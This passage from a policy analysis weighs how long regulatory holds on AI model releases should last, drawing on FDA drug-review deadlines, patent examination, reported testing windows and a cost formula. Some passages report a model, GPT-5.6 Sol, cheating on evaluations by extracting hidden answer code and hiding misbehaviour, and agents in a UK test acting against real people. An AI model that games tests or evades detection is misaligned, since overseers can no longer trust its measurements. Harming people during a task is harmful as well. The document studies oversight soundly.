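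Drug approvals can bunch up before a deadline even if no one rushed. A reviewer who could finish in month eight may take until month ten because nothing is due sooner, much as CFIUS rarely closes an easy case before day 45. These approvals may include both hurried and unhurried reviews, so researchers had to follow the drugs after they went on sale to find out whether the deadline did any harm.

### The dispute over harm

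Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

The paper's text loosely describes the odds ratio of 3.27 as a difference in probability, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Suppose 8.4% of other drugs get a new boxed warning. Multiplying the odds by 3.27 raises that to about 23%, which is less than three times as high. The distinction matters less for withdrawals because they are rarer.

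The estimates are also imprecise, because so few drugs receive boxed warnings or are withdrawn. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Deadline approvals also drew more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to stop selling a dosage form of these drugs, but chance could explain that difference.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. A drug may be safe at one dose and dangerous at another, so a careless label can hurt people even if approving the drug was right. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under a deadline were less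 likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. It is uncertain whether drugs approved in the final two months were even less likely to, because only one of two statistical models showed a significant difference.

An AI review could easily go wrong in the same way. The committee might correctly decide that a model can be released with safeguards, but then choose the safeguards and permitted customers on the last afternoon before the deadline.

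#### The FDA's reply

The FDA responded to Carpenter's 2008 study by publishing its own data on the approval dates, later warnings and withdrawals of 314 drugs. By the FDA's count, five of 88 deadline approvals (5.7%) ended in a safety withdrawal, compared with six of the 226 others (2.7%). Ten of the 88 (11.4%) got a new boxed warning, compared with 19 of the 226 (8.4%). Both differences are in the same direction as Carpenter's but much smaller, and the FDA calculated that gaps of this size could easily arise by chance.

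The withdrawal figures depend on very few drugs. If two of the five withdrawn deadline drugs, such as the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, had counted as ordinary approvals, both rates would have been 3.5%. With so few withdrawals, a real doubling of the risk could also easily go undetected.

A long review doesn't guarantee safety either. The FDA took almost 28 months and three rounds of review to approve another painkiller, Duract, in July 1997, and the drug was off the market within a year.

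FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalyzed Carpenter's 2012 data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the data set contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders, which are factors that could affect both when the FDA approved a drug and how safe it proved. After they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

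The most worrying confounder is the difficulty of the application. If a drug has puzzling side effects, its reviewers will probably use all the time they have. The FDA would then approve it near the deadline, and it might well cause problems later, but the deadline would not have caused them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs for the same disease and adjusting for novelty, priority status and the company's experience. They also matched deadline approvals with similar drugs approved at other times. These methods don't account for a reviewer's private sense that something in the file looks odd.

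Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) again found no association between review time windows and serious safety problems in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which covered 219 drugs. The study tested, among other factors, how close to its target date the FDA had approved each drug, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*. The study concluded that reviewers cannot predict such problems before approval, but this goes further than its evidence, because it tested only features that are easy to count and its sample again contained just 11 withdrawals.

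Downing and colleagues, a team from outside the FDA, got a result closer to Carpenter's. They followed a set of new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted FDA safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, which gave them many more events to study. Healio (2017) reported that the FDA approved 23.6% of the drugs near its review deadline. Those drugs had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of the other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of other drugs. So speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, perhaps because the quickest reviews are of the easiest drugs.

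Most of these figures fit a modest increase in risk better than a sevenfold increase or no increase. Nobody has shown that the deadline causes the increase. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is much stronger.

### Holidays and month ends

Reviewers also respond to dates that carry no penalty. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States, approvals were 45.5% more common in the last ten days of a month than in the other ten-day periods.

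Cohen and colleagues found that American drug approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in Asia rose in the week before Lunar New Year, with no such rise in the United States or Europe. A worldwide trend in drug development would not follow national holidays like this. A yearly quota is also an unlikely explanation, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers are trying to finish pending work before a break.

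Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved in other months. The excess was larger for years in which the regulator had left more of its approvals until December. These reports are a rough measure because popular drugs attract more of them, but the pattern held in American data when the study adjusted for how many people used each drug. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a December review.

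Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They assume that the extra reports reflect real harm caused by hasty review, and they don't count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, slightly less careful review in December could even do more good than harm, though the calendar would still be an odd basis for deciding when to be less careful.

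One proposal is a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before a holiday, which would get one more check in early January before going on sale. For an AI release, someone who took no part in the decision could spend two days rereading any clearance issued in the last hours of a review. The original review period would need to include those two days, or the second reader would face the same deadline.

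### Patent examiners with less time

Studies of drug approvals can't easily separate the effects of a rushed review from those of a difficult drug. Patent applications offer a cleaner test because they are assigned more or less at random to examiners in the same technical group, and the US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they move up the pay scale. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at one of the lower grades and 23.4 hours at the top grade.

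Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. As an examiner's time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the study allowed for experience. The promotion of lenient examiners can't explain this rise, because the study compared each examiner with their own earlier record. The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to write.

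The extra patents seem to have been weaker. When owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application, inventions approved by busier American examiners were less likely to be granted patents there. The main doubt is that promotion also changes other things, such as how much of their own work examiners can sign off on. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which cut examiners' time without reducing supervision.

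Patent examiners with less time grant more applications, rather than just making more mistakes of every kind, because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Finding and writing up a reason takes hours, while granting takes very little work. A committee would be in much the same position if models were released unless it objected, so giving it less time should lead to more releases.

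### Shorter tests at AI companies

Most of the evidence from AI companies is what testers have told reporters. Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" was about OpenAI's priorities in general, but a year later testers told the Financial Times how much time they were given to test models. According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of that report, OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before its release but was giving some of them less than a week with o3, a newer model. One tester called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

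The cut in testing time from six months to a week probably overstates how much less thorough OpenAI's testing became. Testers knew little about what GPT-4 might be able to do, and by 2025 they had ready-made tests and better tools. But the same sources said they had discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months of testing, so a one-week test would have missed them.

Testers also worried that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released, or relied on results from an earlier model, TechBriefly reported in a separate article. Both practices are tempting when a launch is close, because the developer can start testing before the final version exists. They also make it harder to know whether the results apply to the released model. For example, a test run before the last round of training can't detect an improvement in hacking skills from that round.

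The time for outside tests still seemed to be shrinking in 2026. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some testers said they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios linked the change to the pace of development and the rising cost of computing as well as the race to market, so launch dates are probably only part of the cause.

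Limited access to the model may further reduce how much testers can do in the days they get. They often share a single connection with a cap on use. Suppose a thorough test needs 60,000 attempts to break the safeguards and the cap allows 3,000 a day. The test will take 20 days even if the testers are ready on the first day. A law that guaranteed a 14-day review but not enough access would let them complete only 70% of the attempts.

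Harder tests can also cost a lot, and an extra month would not help a tester who can't afford the materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a tougher version of a cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which tests frontier models, thinks the testing windows are short because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who insists on another two weeks may worry about being left out next time. FDA reviewers don't have this problem, because a drug company can't choose a different US regulator to review its application.

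This evidence is all testimony from people whose work would be easier with more time, and no study has checked whether models that had shorter tests did more harm. Developers also don't always keep to a launch date. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. Still, the complaints come from several testers over more than a year, and they describe practical limits that a developer could easily disprove by publishing how much time and what access each tester had.

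Some testers, including Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, would start their work while the model is still in training. That would leave less to do in the final weeks, though someone would still have to check the finished version.

### A late decision and a lost power

An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day of a review can refuse to approve the drug and send the application back with a list of faults. This meets the deadline and leaves the next step to the company. The reviewer can also miss the deadline, which hurts the agency's record and may eventually cost it money, but the drug stays off the market. If the company submits important new data late in the review, the deadline can also be extended by three months.

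Missing a deadline has much worse consequences for an AI committee if its hold then lapses, because the developer can release the model and, if the lapse counts as full approval, the committee may lose the power to object. Such a committee should rarely miss a deadline by accident, but its members may object to a harmless model just to keep control over its release.

The drug studies can't show how often deadlines lead to needless refusals. Carpenter and colleagues included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't see when regulators rejected a drug. A good application rejected under deadline pressure would therefore appear in neither study unless the drug won approval later. Frakes and Wasserman did count refusals, and found that patent examiners with less time made fewer of them. But members of an AI safety committee have to fear that a wrong approval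 could lead to catastrophe, which patent examiners rarely do, and that fear could make them refuse more often when time is short.

The FDA's penalty for late reviews falls on its own budget, so managers have a reason to hurry their staff. An AI committee might have no budget at stake but face pressure from a board that has already announced a launch. Lawmakers could recreate the FDA's problem by funding an AI regulator with developers' fees and cutting that funding when reviews run late.

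Drug companies don't set the length of the FDA's review period, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign that they time their applications to exploit a December rush. An AI developer might have more reason to time its filing. It decides when to file, often knows its launch date months ahead, and may deal with a committee of five or six people whose holidays are predictable. For example, it could file so that a 30-day hold begins on 26 November and ends during the holidays, on 26 December.

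An AI committee would also need a long time to learn whether its deadlines were doing harm. Among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety problem, half took more than 4.2 years to show it, and researchers needed hundreds of drugs to see a pattern. An AI committee might review a dozen models a year, and developers replace most of them within months. Within its first year, however, the committee could measure how much testing remained unfinished at each decision and how many of its clearances came in the last two days before a deadline.

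## How long a hold should last

A hold should give testers time to find a serious fault and the developer time to fix it. US proposals use 30, 45 or 90 days, but the right length depends on how fast testing finds faults and how much harm each day of delay does. Recent reviews suggest that a week of testing finds only the obvious problems, and that a substantially new model needs about four weeks.

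### How long testers have had

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside testers should get at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get far less. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

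*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, has the fullest list of access times. Miclchen used an AI model to search developers' documents and then spot-checked the results. The table combines some of those entries with two later ones. One is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, and the other is from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

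| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US testing centre, CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
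| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

None of these reviews reached the European standard of four weeks. They may not be typical, because developers don't always disclose access times. They also don't show a steady decline in access time, since SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5.

### What testers could not finish

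Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 but couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic quotes METR as saying a more confident assessment would need "more time, evaluations, and information". For Mythos 5.1, METR again called its work preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

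Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and try common attacks, but they usually can't design a test for an ability nobody has seen before, build the software it needs, or repeat a run that failed. The drawback of a longer review is that the developer may change the model before it ends.

Testers also lose some of the days they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites updates that invalidate earlier results and software bugs that appear only after hours of testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that when the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra in its hardest simulated network, an infrastructure problem stopped the last of 12 tests.

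A longer hold won't help if the test doesn't work. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and the higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR concluded that it had no robust measurement. Another two weeks of the same tests would probably not have produced one.

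The testing budget matters as well. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A 30-day hold with a small computing budget may therefore reveal less than a 15-day hold with a large one.

Sometimes the best-qualified tester isn't available. The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work. A two-week review that began in mid-September would have fallen entirely within the pause.

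Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although it gave access to similar US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A hold that depends on one tester should have a backup tester.

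### How long repairs take

SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra gives the clearest dates for finding a fault, fixing it and retesting. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, one of which refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

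The cycle from first warning to final report took 14 days. The fault was fairly mild, since versions with all their safeguards on had refused the requests throughout. Anthropic took slightly longer, 19 days, to get Fable 5 back online, but it spent some of that time negotiating with the government.

Faults in the model itself can take longer to fix than faults in its safeguards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after poor alignment results and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. OpenAI may have been working on the later model anyway, so the 50 days are only a rough measure of repair time. Still, a 45-day hold would be long enough for about three cycles like SecureBio's but might be too short for one like GPT-6.1 Astra's.

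### New models every few weeks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, the card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with gaps of 21, 24 and 39 days. OpenAI's flagship models came further apart. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a staged rollout that began 56 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed 75 days after that.

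A long wait wouldn't necessarily mean fewer models, because a developer could release them just as often, each one later, but the reviews would overlap. At Anthropic's summer pace of one model every 28 days, a 14-day review would leave the committee free of Anthropic's models half the time. With a 59-day review, it would usually have two of them under review at once, plus everyone else's. If the number of testers stayed the same, each model would get less attention per day, and some of the extra time would be wasted.

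### A simple formula

The formula below illustrates which facts should make a hold longer or shorter. Its inputs are invented, and nobody has proposed it as a rule.

Suppose a hold lasts T days and each day costs c dollars. The model has a serious fault with probability p, and releasing it with that fault would cause a loss of L dollars. Testers take τ (tau) days on average to find such a fault, and their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do. The chance that they still haven't found it after T days is exp(−T/τ). If τ is ten days, they will have missed 37% of faults after ten days, 14% after 20 and 5% after 30.

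The expected total cost is the cost of the delay plus the expected loss from a missed fault:

C(T) = cT + pL·exp(−T/τ)

Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as one more day reduces the expected loss by more than c. The expected loss falls by (pL/τ)·exp(−T/τ) per day, so the best moment to stop is when

(pL/τ)·exp(−T/τ) = c

Rearranging gives exp(T/τ) = pL/(cτ). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the best length:

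T* = τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

This is a minimum because the second derivative of C, (pL/τ²)·exp(−T/τ), is always positive. If pL is no larger than cτ, even the first day costs at least as much as it saves, and the best wait is zero.

Suppose τ is ten days, a day's delay costs $5 million, the chance of a serious fault is 2% and the loss from one would be $10 billion. Then pL is $200 million and cτ is $50 million. Their ratio is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the best wait is about 1.39τ, or 14 days. By then, testers would still miss a quarter of serious faults, and the expected loss would be $50 million. Another day of testing would reduce that by about a tenth, or $5 million, which equals the cost of the day's delay.

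If the loss would be $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the best wait rises from about 14 days to about 37. It rises by only 23 days because testing finds most of the faults early.

| Invented case | p | L | τ | Best wait | Serious faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 2% | $10 billion | 10 days | 14 days | 25% |
| New model, larger possible loss | 2% | $100 billion | 10 days | 37 days | 2.5% |
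| Small update | 0.2% | $10 billion | 10 days | None | All |
| Slow tests | 2% | $10 billion | 60 days | None | All |
| Slow tests, larger possible loss | 2% | $100 billion | 60 days | 114 days | 15% |

Nobody knows the possible loss, L, to within a factor of ten, so the committee should compare the costs of holding too briefly and too long. If it waits 14 days when L is $100 billion, the expected cost is $563 million, compared with $234 million for the best wait. If it waits 37 days when L is only $10 billion, the expected cost is $190 million, compared with $119 million for the best wait. With these inputs, an unsure committee should lean towards the longer hold.

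The rows for slow tests use an average detection time of 60 days, which is plausible because TechBriefly reported that GPT-4's testers discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. When tests are that slow and the loss is $10 billion, the formula gives a hold of zero days. The model is still risky, with an expected loss of $200 million, but waiting reduces that risk too slowly to justify the $5 million a day it costs. Giving testers better access, or limiting who can use the model, would do more good than a longer hold.

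The formula also shows why even a careful, honest developer might choose a shorter wait than the public would want. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of a $100 billion loss would treat L as $10 billion and wait 14 days instead of 37.

### What the formula leaves out

Some faults won't show up in any test before release. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to hide misbehaviour. But if later models seemed better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It said that ordinary pre-release tests can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. If half of all serious faults never show up in tests, the best wait in the first example falls from 14 days to seven, and $100 million of expected loss remains however long the committee waits. Faults that tests can't find are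 a reason to monitor the model after release, or not to release it, rather than to extend the hold.

The daily cost of a hold should include the benefits users lose as well as the developer's lost sales. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix its systems, so a delay leaves those systems exposed for longer. If including these lost benefits doubles the daily cost to $10 million, the best wait again falls to about seven days. A committee that counted only the developer's revenue would hold useful models for too long.

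If a competitor releases a similar model on day 10 of a hold, the developer loses more by waiting, and the rest of the hold prevents less harm because attackers can use the competitor's model. This argument for a shorter hold is strongest when the competitor's model is equally dangerous and not under a hold itself. A rule that covered every domestic developer would weaken the argument but not eliminate it while foreign models remained exempt.

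Testing also has its own dangers, as the UK institute's incident showed, so more of it isn't automatically safer.

The assumption that testers are equally likely to find a fault each day is too simple, because they probably find the easy faults first and then slow down. The ten-day average is also a guess. A committee could improve it by recording when each serious fault was found, including faults found after release. Counting only the faults found during reviews would make testing look faster than it is.

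### Why two stages usually beat one long wait

The formula sets the same wait for every release, but a committee can adjust the wait based on what it learns about a model in the first two weeks. If nothing looks wrong, it can allow the release, and if something does, it can impose a longer hold on that model alone.

Suppose every developer waits 14 days and the committee then holds 9% of releases, roughly the share of new drug applications that the FDA held in 2013, for another 45 days. The average wait is 14 + 0.09 × 45, or about 18 days. Requiring the full 59 days from everyone would not lengthen the review of suspicious models, but it would delay the other 91% by an extra 45 days. Over 100 releases, the two-stage rule avoids about 4,100 days of delay, worth about $20 billion at $5 million a day.

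If the committee instead held a fifth of all releases, the average wait would be 23 days. Even if it held half, the average would be under 37 days.

But the two-stage rule only works if the first stage flags the harmful models. A harmful model that looks fine on day 14 is released, whereas a 59-day hold would give testers another six weeks to catch it. This hardly matters if the possible loss is $10 billion and the other inputs are the same as in the first example, because 59 days of delay cost $295 million, more than the entire expected loss of $200 million without testing. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the first stage would have to flag about 90% of seriously faulty models for the two-stage rule to do as well as holding every model for 59 days.

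The 90% figure may be realistic, because within two weeks the committee only has to notice something that needs explaining, not prove that a model is dangerous. SecureBio noticed something of this kind after four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's failure to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities could also justify more testing. But a 14-day screen could have missed the abilities that GPT-4's testers found so late, so the first stage should be longer for a model with abilities that testers haven't seen before. Four weeks would match the European standard, and if 9% of releases went to a second stage, the average wait would be about 32 days.

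The time needed for repairs is another reason to use two stages. Only developers with a fault to fix need that time, so adding two weeks for repairs to every developer's wait would mostly delay models with nothing to repair.

Earlier access could shorten the first stage without reducing testing. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to models that materially advance capabilities.

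### Small updates and open weights

A minor update to a model that testers already know is much less likely to add a serious fault. If the chance is 0.2%, the formula gives no wait, and a day or two of automated checks might be enough. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest basic access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability.

But small risks can add up. Ten updates that each have a 0.2% chance of adding a serious fault together have about a 2% chance, the same as the new model in the first example. The committee should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, so that a series of minor changes eventually triggers a new full review.

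Open weights need a longer wait because nobody can recall them, so the loss from a mistake is larger. They also take more work to test, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and testers need to try this too. Charnock and colleagues note that permission to retrain a model is especially valuable when its users will be able to modify it. If these extra tests double the average detection time to 20 days, and the possible loss is $100 billion, the formula gives a wait of about 60 days.

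After 60 days, testers in this example would still miss about 5% of serious faults, which is another reason not to treat the committee's silence as permission to publish weights.

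## Rules for extending, pausing and restarting the clock

Testers get the full 45 days of a 45-day hold only if they have the finished model and the developer's own results on the first day. A developer can shorten the real review by filing before the model is finished, and a committee can lengthen it by asking another question whenever the deadline approaches. The table below lists the main ways developers and committees can do this, with a rule against each and the drawback of that rule. No known AI law contains all of these rules, so most of them come from drug, investment and water law.

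| Who | Tactic | Rule against it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Announces a launch date before filing | The clock starts only on a complete filing, and members must ignore the date | Less certain publicity |
| Developer | Files an unfinished model | The filing must contain the version to be released | Testing starts later |
| Developer | Sends key results late | Late material adds days | A developer may hide late findings |
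| Developer | Swaps in a new version near the end | The change restarts all or part of the review | Repairs take longer |
| Managers | Press members to lift a hold early | Lifting takes more votes than extending | A minority can delay a harmless model |
| Committee | Keeps asking for information | Only one list of questions stops the clock | Longer lists |
| Committee | Gives no reasons | Written reasons within days | Hurried reasons |
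| Committee | Gets "voluntary" extensions by threat | One extension, on written findings, and a total cap | Less room for useful cooperation |
| Both | Withdraw and refile | One refiling, with days already used carried over | More refusals at the cap |

### What counts as a filing

Companies often choose a launch date first and count back from it to decide when to file. EMA (2024), a workshop report from the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, describes makers of generic drugs doing this. An AI developer that wants to launch on 1 December and expects a 30-day review will be tempted to file on 1 November, even if the model isn't finished.

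In 2023, 42% of drug companies seeking EU approval asked for extra time to answer questions because their data had not been mature enough when they filed, according to EMA's *Improving efficiency of approval process for new medicines in the EU*.

The FDA tries to settle what a complete application contains before it arrives. *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency's current agreement with the drug industry, calls for the FDA and the company to discuss the contents at a meeting about two months before filing. For entirely new drugs, the FDA then takes 60 days to check the application, and the review clock starts only after that. If major parts are missing, the FDA can refuse to file the application. The company can insist on a review anyway, but the FDA will then generally ignore anything it sends later and ask it no questions, so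 the company gets a deadline without the chance to fix mistakes.

An AI committee could make the same check in three days if the filing identified the exact version by a digital fingerprint of its weights and safeguard settings. But a committee that disliked a release could keep calling the filing incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did, for better reasons, with thalidomide. A fixed list of required contents prevents that, but if the list is short, reviewers may have to ask for more information after the clock has started. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules for state water quality reviews that included a short list of what applicants must file (EPA 2026). The California Attorney General objected that this list would make decisions less efficient.

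Launch announcements are harder to control. Since January 2025, the EMA has charged companies a fee each time they move a filing more than 60 days from the date they first declared, even if they have a good reason. *Focus group on submission predictability* (Day, 2026) reports that the share of applications arriving on time rose from 48% in the second half of 2023 to 57% in the second half of 2025. The agency was also urging companies to keep to their dates, so the fee accounts for only part of the increase.

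A similar fee would help an AI committee book its testers, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from promising customers a model by a set date. A law against such promises would restrict speech more directly than the hold does. It seems better for developers to adopt the policy themselves and for the rule to tell committee members to disregard any announced date, although nobody could really enforce that instruction once members had seen the announcement.

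### The FDA's three-month extension

A major amendment is a large addition to a drug application already under review, such as the report of a big new safety study or a substantial re-analysis of an old one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendments to an unapproved NDA, supplement, or resubmission* lets the FDA add three months to the review or defer the new material to the next round if the amendment arrives in the last three months. By submitting it, the company legally agrees to the extra time. The FDA's current agreement with industry lets it extend the review for a major amendment at any point. Both texts allow only one such extension per round.

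In August 2006, the FDA extended its review of Wyeth's antidepressant desvenlafaxine by three months. FDAnews reported the new deadline as 22 January 2007 (*FDA Extends Review of Wyeth's NDA Due to New Data*, 2006). Wyeth therefore knew more than seven weeks before the original October deadline that it would not get a decision that month.

An earlier version of the FDA rule ordinarily added only as much time as reviewers needed for the new information, up to 180 days. That is fairer in principle, but it invites a dispute over the length of every extension. A flat three-month extension is cruder but easier to plan around.

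The FDA also limits the reasons for an extension. Except in rare circumstances, the new material should be capable of fixing the application's problems and leading to approval in the same round, so reviewers can't extend a review over minor late data. Reviewers came to rely on the extension. Pink Sheet's *User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success* found that by 2015, when the FDA approved 87% of its new drugs in the first round, major amendments were replacing refusal letters. This benefits companies, because after a refusal they must resubmit and wait another two or six months. But a review counted as "on time" may have ended three months after its original date.

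The FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would add another ground for extending the clock, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The agency could extend once, by three months, when inspectors have found faults at a factory and the company has met with the agency to discuss its repairs. An outside assessor would study how often extensions happen and how to avoid needless ones.

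A three-month extension equals 30% of the FDA's standard ten-month review and half of its six-month priority review. The same proportions of a 45-day AI hold would be about 14 to 23 days. SecureBio took 14 days from its first warning about GPT-6.2 Astra to its final report, so a two-week extension for important late results seems about right.

A developer that finds a bad result on day 40 loses two weeks by reporting it and may lose nothing by concealing it. At the hypothetical $5 million a day used earlier, that delay costs $70 million. To deter concealment, a fine would have to exceed that amount, or $140 million if the developer thought it had an even chance of escaping detection. The FDA removes some of the temptation by also allowing itself three extra months when it finds that a company failed to list a factory that needs inspection.

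### When the version changes

Under its real-estate rules, CFIUS may reject a notice at any time if the transaction materially changes or if new information contradicts what the parties said (Code of Federal Regulations, *Deferral, rejection, or disposition of certain voluntary notices*). The matching rule for investments, also in the Code, gives the example of a notice that describes one company as a passive investor when later papers show that it can appoint two directors. An AI committee might similarly reject a filing that described a model as unable to run code unsupervised if the test logs recorded it doing so.

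A full restart after every change would penalize developers for making the repairs the committee wanted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could respond to poor test results by requiring more tests, more safeguards or further training. New safeguards and further training both produce a new version, so meeting either requirement would restart the clock.

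The FDA sorts resubmissions by size, and aims to answer the smaller ones in two months and the larger ones in six. For AI, a new filter might get a one-week review, which is how long SecureBio took to report on the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Further training that could change the model's abilities would restart the review. Developers will tend to describe large changes as small ones, so the committee should choose the category. The FDA also bars companies from using a major amendment to claim a new use for a drug, and an AI rule could bar developers from adding a new tool or ability in a late version.

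The same problem continues after launch, and *Certified Safe* cites changes to deployed models as one reason a regulator needs approval powers.

### Pausing for answers

The EMA stops its clock while a company answers questions. Companies get three months to answer the questions sent on day 120 of the assessment and one month to answer those sent on day 180, and each time they can request an extension of up to the same length. In 2023, these pauses averaged 198 days in total, on top of 204 days of assessment, so the average review took 13 months instead of the official seven or so.

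In July 2024 EMA stopped granting extra time for problems that companies could have foreseen or that came from immature applications. Its expert committees now discuss every request, according to EMA's *Mid-year report 2025*. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* reports that the average pause fell to 159 days that year, 46 days below the 2022 peak. Pink Sheet's *EMA's Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* found that companies refused extra time still answered within the agreed period, and none withdrew. Some had evidently been asking for time they didn't need. An AI developer whose experiment really takes another three weeks would need the extra time.

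Committees can abuse pauses too. If each question stops the clock, a committee that asks one on day 10, another on day 20 and another on day 28 can keep a 30-day review going for months. The EMA limits this by sending its questions at set points, and US merger officials put theirs in a single second request. An AI committee should also get one list of questions that stops the clock. It could ask more later, but without stopping the clock again. Reviewers will respond by listing everything they might want, so the independent official who settles disputes over completeness should also be able to strike out irrelevant questions.

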